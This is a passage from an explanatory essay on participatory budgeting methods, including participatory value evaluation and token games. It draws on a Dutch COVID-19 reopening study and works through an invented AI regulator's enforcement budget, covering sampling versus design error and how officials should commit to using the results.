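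The researchers varied the estimates at random. For example, some people saw that reopening contact professions would cause 200 extra deaths among people over 70, while others saw 400, 600 or 1,000. Comparing their choices allowed the researchers to estimate how much each effect mattered, and how appealing each option was apart from those effects:

appeal of an option = exp(the option's own score + the sum of each effect × its weight)

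Eight options make 256 possible packages. For each package that fit within the limit, the researchers added up the appeal of its options and counted unused hospital capacity as a benefit. They looked for the package with the highest total under each of three sets of assumptions.

| Assumptions about the effects | Best package | Added pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Contact professions, other businesses except hospitality, family visits | 32% |
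| Pessimistic | Contact professions | 15% |
| Optimistic | The three above, nursing home visits, small groups of young people | 34% |

This is a good way to report an uncertain result. Contact professions appear in all three packages, so that recommendation doesn't depend on which forecast is right.

Another result is much less certain. Mouter and colleagues report that participants valued preventing 100 deaths among people under 70 as much as preventing 168 among older people. If the errors in the two underlying estimates are independent, the 95% interval around 168 runs from roughly 90 to 250, so participants may have valued the two groups equally. The number of deaths shown also had little influence on people's choices. The researchers estimate that showing 1,000 deaths among older people instead of 200 made an option only about 4% less appealing. People seem to have judged the options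 mostly on other grounds, such as fairness. Many opposed special treatment for the north because they thought it would divide the country.

The sample also matters. The researchers ran the exercise with a panel of 3,358 people chosen to represent Dutch adults by age and gender, and also opened it to volunteers. The 26,293 volunteers recommended packages that added 32% to the pressure on average, compared with 28% for the panel. The best packages in the table are based on both groups' answers, 89% of which came from volunteers. Correcting for the high number of educated participants didn't change the best package, but this correction can't account for every difference between volunteers and other people.

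Separating the groups is hard because PVE needs so many participants. Mouter and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 10,000 to get statistically significant estimates for all the options and effects they studied. Boxebeld, Mouter and van Exel (2023), in *Participatory Value Evaluation (PVE)*, explain that each person chooses only one package, so the method yields less information per participant than methods with repeated choices. They add that comparing every option at once may be mentally demanding, and that nobody had yet properly tested the method's validity. Mouter owns shares in Populytics, a company that sells PVE, so independent tests would be especially useful.

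The consultancies Ecorys and Movares evaluated PVE for the Dutch Ministry of Infrastructure and Water Management in *PWE en het MIRT-proces* (2024). They found it useful for clarifying a project's goals and for reaching people who don't attend public meetings. They also warned that the results may not apply to other projects, because they depend on which options participants see and possibly on the wording. Most officials can't follow the statistics that turn answers into a measure of public value. PVE results therefore depend on the choice of options, as a token game's do, but the calculation is more complicated.

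PVE can let people change the total budget. Boxebeld and colleagues reviewed eight published applications. In two of them, on flood protection and city transport, participants could spend more or less than the target budget if they accepted higher or lower taxes. None of the eight concerned AI or digital policy, and there seems to be no published example on AI policy since.

A budget exercise could suit some AI rules. Participants might choose among compulsory audits, licences for powerful models, incident reports and human review of automated decisions, with a limit on the total cost to small companies. The effects would be hard to estimate. If experts disagree about whether licences would prevent one serious accident in a decade or none, showing participants any single number would make the choice look better informed than it is. The organiser could show low estimates to some participants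 and high estimates to others, but should tell them that the figures vary, because some participants in the Dutch exercise found the variation suspicious.

### Dividing a regulator's enforcement budget

An ordinary token game is enough when the decision is about money. Suppose an AI regulator will have an extra £20 million for enforcement next year and wants the public's advice on dividing it among five tasks. Each token is worth £200,000. The costs below are invented.

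| Task | What the regulator would enforce | What one token would buy |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | Rules on AI that helps decide who gets jobs, loans and benefits | 10 inspections |
| Models | Safety rules for the most powerful AI models | Half a full test of one model |
| Fraud | Laws against scams that use cloned voices or fake videos | 40 investigations |
| Data | Limits on using personal data to train AI | 4 investigations |
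| Products | Safety rules for AI in toys, cars and medical devices | 25 product tests |

"Taking companies to court" isn't on the list because any task may lead to court. Each task includes its own legal costs, so participants don't have to guess how many tokens to set aside for lawyers. The exercise also leaves out the regulator's existing budget, which is already committed to staff and cases.

Members of the public should help write the list before anyone receives tokens. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (2024) describes a similar process in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân in 2020. Organisers consulted 45 citizens to develop six options for energy policy, then 1,376 participants divided 100 points among those options. The AI regulator should also publish the suggestions it rejected and its reasons.

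The regulator should invite adults at random by post to keep campaigns from filling the sample with their supporters. It should also pay participants for their time and offer a paper version. A single-use code in each letter would stop people from answering twice. Participants could still pass the task to an AI agent, so staff could phone a random tenth of them and ask them to explain their largest allocation.

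The regulator can also run a version open to anyone, but should report it separately because different people may volunteer each time. *Opinion Change or Differential Turnout* had to examine whether opinions on the police in Austin had changed or whether different residents had taken part. Inviting a new random sample each year reduces this problem, though people can still decline.

Participants would type their numbers into blank boxes beside a running total, so they see no starting figures. Barnes and colleagues point out that the public knows little about what governments already spend, so participants need some facts about it. To limit anchoring, the regulator would show them these facts only after their first answer, then let them revise it. The regulator should announce beforehand that the second answer counts, and it should publish both answers.

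The questionnaire should also include ordinary questions that ask participants to rate each task's importance from 1 to 5, whether the regulator should do it at all, and whether the regulator should spend the extra £20 million. The answers would reveal opposition and indifference that the token allocations don't show.

It would also help to have participants choose between two finished budgets. *How to build a campfire?* (2026) describes a neighbourhood exercise in which people divided 45 points among nine statements about what mattered to them. In the next task, those who gave the most points to low costs generally chose individual solutions, even though these cost more. They may have valued the freedom to choose more than their points implied, or they may not have connected the two tasks. An organiser who had only the points would have concluded that these people wanted the cheapest solution.

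The mean is a reasonable aggregation rule here. With 1,000 participants, one person who changes an allocation from 0 to 100 moves the mean by only 0.1 tokens, and everyone can check the calculation. A strategyproof rule would make more sense if a few companies and charities were dividing the budget. The regulator should announce its chosen rule before sending the first invitation, so that nobody can try several rules and keep the one with the most convenient result.

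Finally, the regulator should publish the anonymous answers, every version of the questionnaire and the number of people who declined. Ecorys and Movares recommend having a second research team analyse the same PVE data. As a stricter test, they also recommend dividing a group of citizens in two and having a different agency study each half. Reanalysing the data can catch calculation mistakes, but only a separate study can show whether another organiser would have obtained a different answer.

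### Sampling error and design error

Public reports often give a margin of error, but it usually covers only the error from asking a sample instead of everyone. For the mean of a simple random sample, the 95% margin is

1.96 × standard deviation / √(number of participants)

If allocations to fraud have a standard deviation of 20 tokens and 1,000 people take part, the margin of error is 1.96 × 20 / √1,000, or about 1.2 tokens. It falls to about 0.6 with 4,000 people and 0.2 with 30,000.

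Suppose the way the list divides the tasks adds 10 tokens to one of them, a small effect compared with some of the menu effects in earlier experiments. That error is eight times the sampling margin, and recruiting more people would not reduce it. It is about as large as the margin for a random sample of 16 people. An organiser with money to spare should therefore usually test another version of the list before enlarging the sample.

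In this invented example, the regulator could recruit 3,000 people and randomly assign 1,000 to each of three versions of the exercise. The first version lists the five tasks. The second splits the line for decisions into one for jobs and one for loans and benefits. The third splits the line for models into one for cyberattack tests and one for biological weapons tests. The regulator would add the split lines back together before comparing the averages.

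| Task | Five tasks | Decisions split | Models split | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 30 | 26 | 27 | 26–30 |
| Decisions | 24 | 33 | 21 | 21–33 |
| Models | 16 | 14 | 25 | 14–25 |
| Data | 17 | 15 | 15 | 15–17 |
| Products | 13 | 12 | 12 | 12–13 |

To allow for sampling error, the regulator can extend each range by 1.2 tokens at both ends. Fraud then gets about 25 to 31 tokens, or £5.0 million to £6.2 million. Decisions gets 20 to 34 tokens, or £4.0 million to £6.8 million.

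Fraud is at least 11 tokens ahead of data and products in every version. But it leads decisions in two versions and trails it in the third, so the regulator shouldn't announce either fraud or decisions as the public's top priority.

Averaging the three versions would give fraud 27.7 tokens, but that figure depends on which versions the regulator happened to test, so it is less precise than the decimal suggests. The ranges also depend on that choice, because they show only how much allocations differed across these three versions. If all three described fraud in alarming terms, its share could be too high in every column.

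The regulator still has to turn these ranges into a budget. One solution is to give each task the lowest figure in its range, before the allowance for sampling error. That commits 26 + 21 + 14 + 15 + 12 = 88 tokens, or £17.6 million. Officials then use expert advice to divide the remaining £2.4 million and explain how they did it. This gives the public some influence without claiming that the exercise settled the whole budget. It would work less well if the results differed more between versions, because officials would then control more of the money.

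### What officials may do with the result

Officials can misuse even a well-run exercise by claiming that it answered a broader question than it did. Suppose the regulator left police use of AI off the list because a minister objected. If it then announces that the public supports its enforcement priorities, it is using participants' answers to defend leaving out a task they had no chance to fund. It could honestly say that participants put fraud ahead of data and products among the five tasks it offered.

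Published rules can make this harder. According to the Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat, officials on large Dutch transport projects must describe how they involved the public and whether this led to new solutions or alternatives. Later, they must also explain how people's contributions affected the decision. The rules don't prescribe a method, so they could apply to a budget exercise as well as to public meetings. An AI regulator could follow them by publishing the public's range beside the final budget and giving a reason wherever the two differ.

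A specific commitment is easier to check than a promise to listen. After a PVE on the Lelylijn, a proposed railway in the north of the Netherlands, the responsible minister said that the project team would weigh the public's goals when comparing routes. The team could keep that promise without changing anything. A commitment such as "We will explain any task that we fund outside the public's range" is more useful, because a journalist can compare the funding with the range and see which tasks need an explanation.

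The commitment also has to come before the decision, because a decision that matches the exercise's result isn't evidence that the public affected it. The Dutch COVID-19 researchers shared their draft results with officials on 4 May 2020 and their final results on 6 May. That day, the government decided to begin relaxing the rules for contact professions, as participants had recommended. The researchers say they don't know whether their work had any influence, and they had no contact with parliament.

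IEAI (2025), a research institute for AI ethics, lists linking public input to policy design among the persistent challenges of public participation. OECD's *Citizen participation in the age of artificial intelligence* suggests that governments can strengthen trust by giving people "meaningful and impactful" opportunities to take part, which requires more than collecting their answers. For international AI governance, Davies, in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, calls on leaders to create "docking points" for hearing and considering evidence from public deliberations. A regulator's annual budget meeting could serve the same purpose on a smaller scale.

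The result doesn't have to be binding. In the COVID-19 exercise, 69% of participants thought that the government should give more weight to experts' advice than to the public's, and only 5% thought the opposite. A regulator may have good reasons to depart from the public's allocation, such as a new kind of attack or a legal duty that participants didn't know about. But officials shouldn't hold the exercise if the budget is already final or if they can't name a decision that the answers might change.
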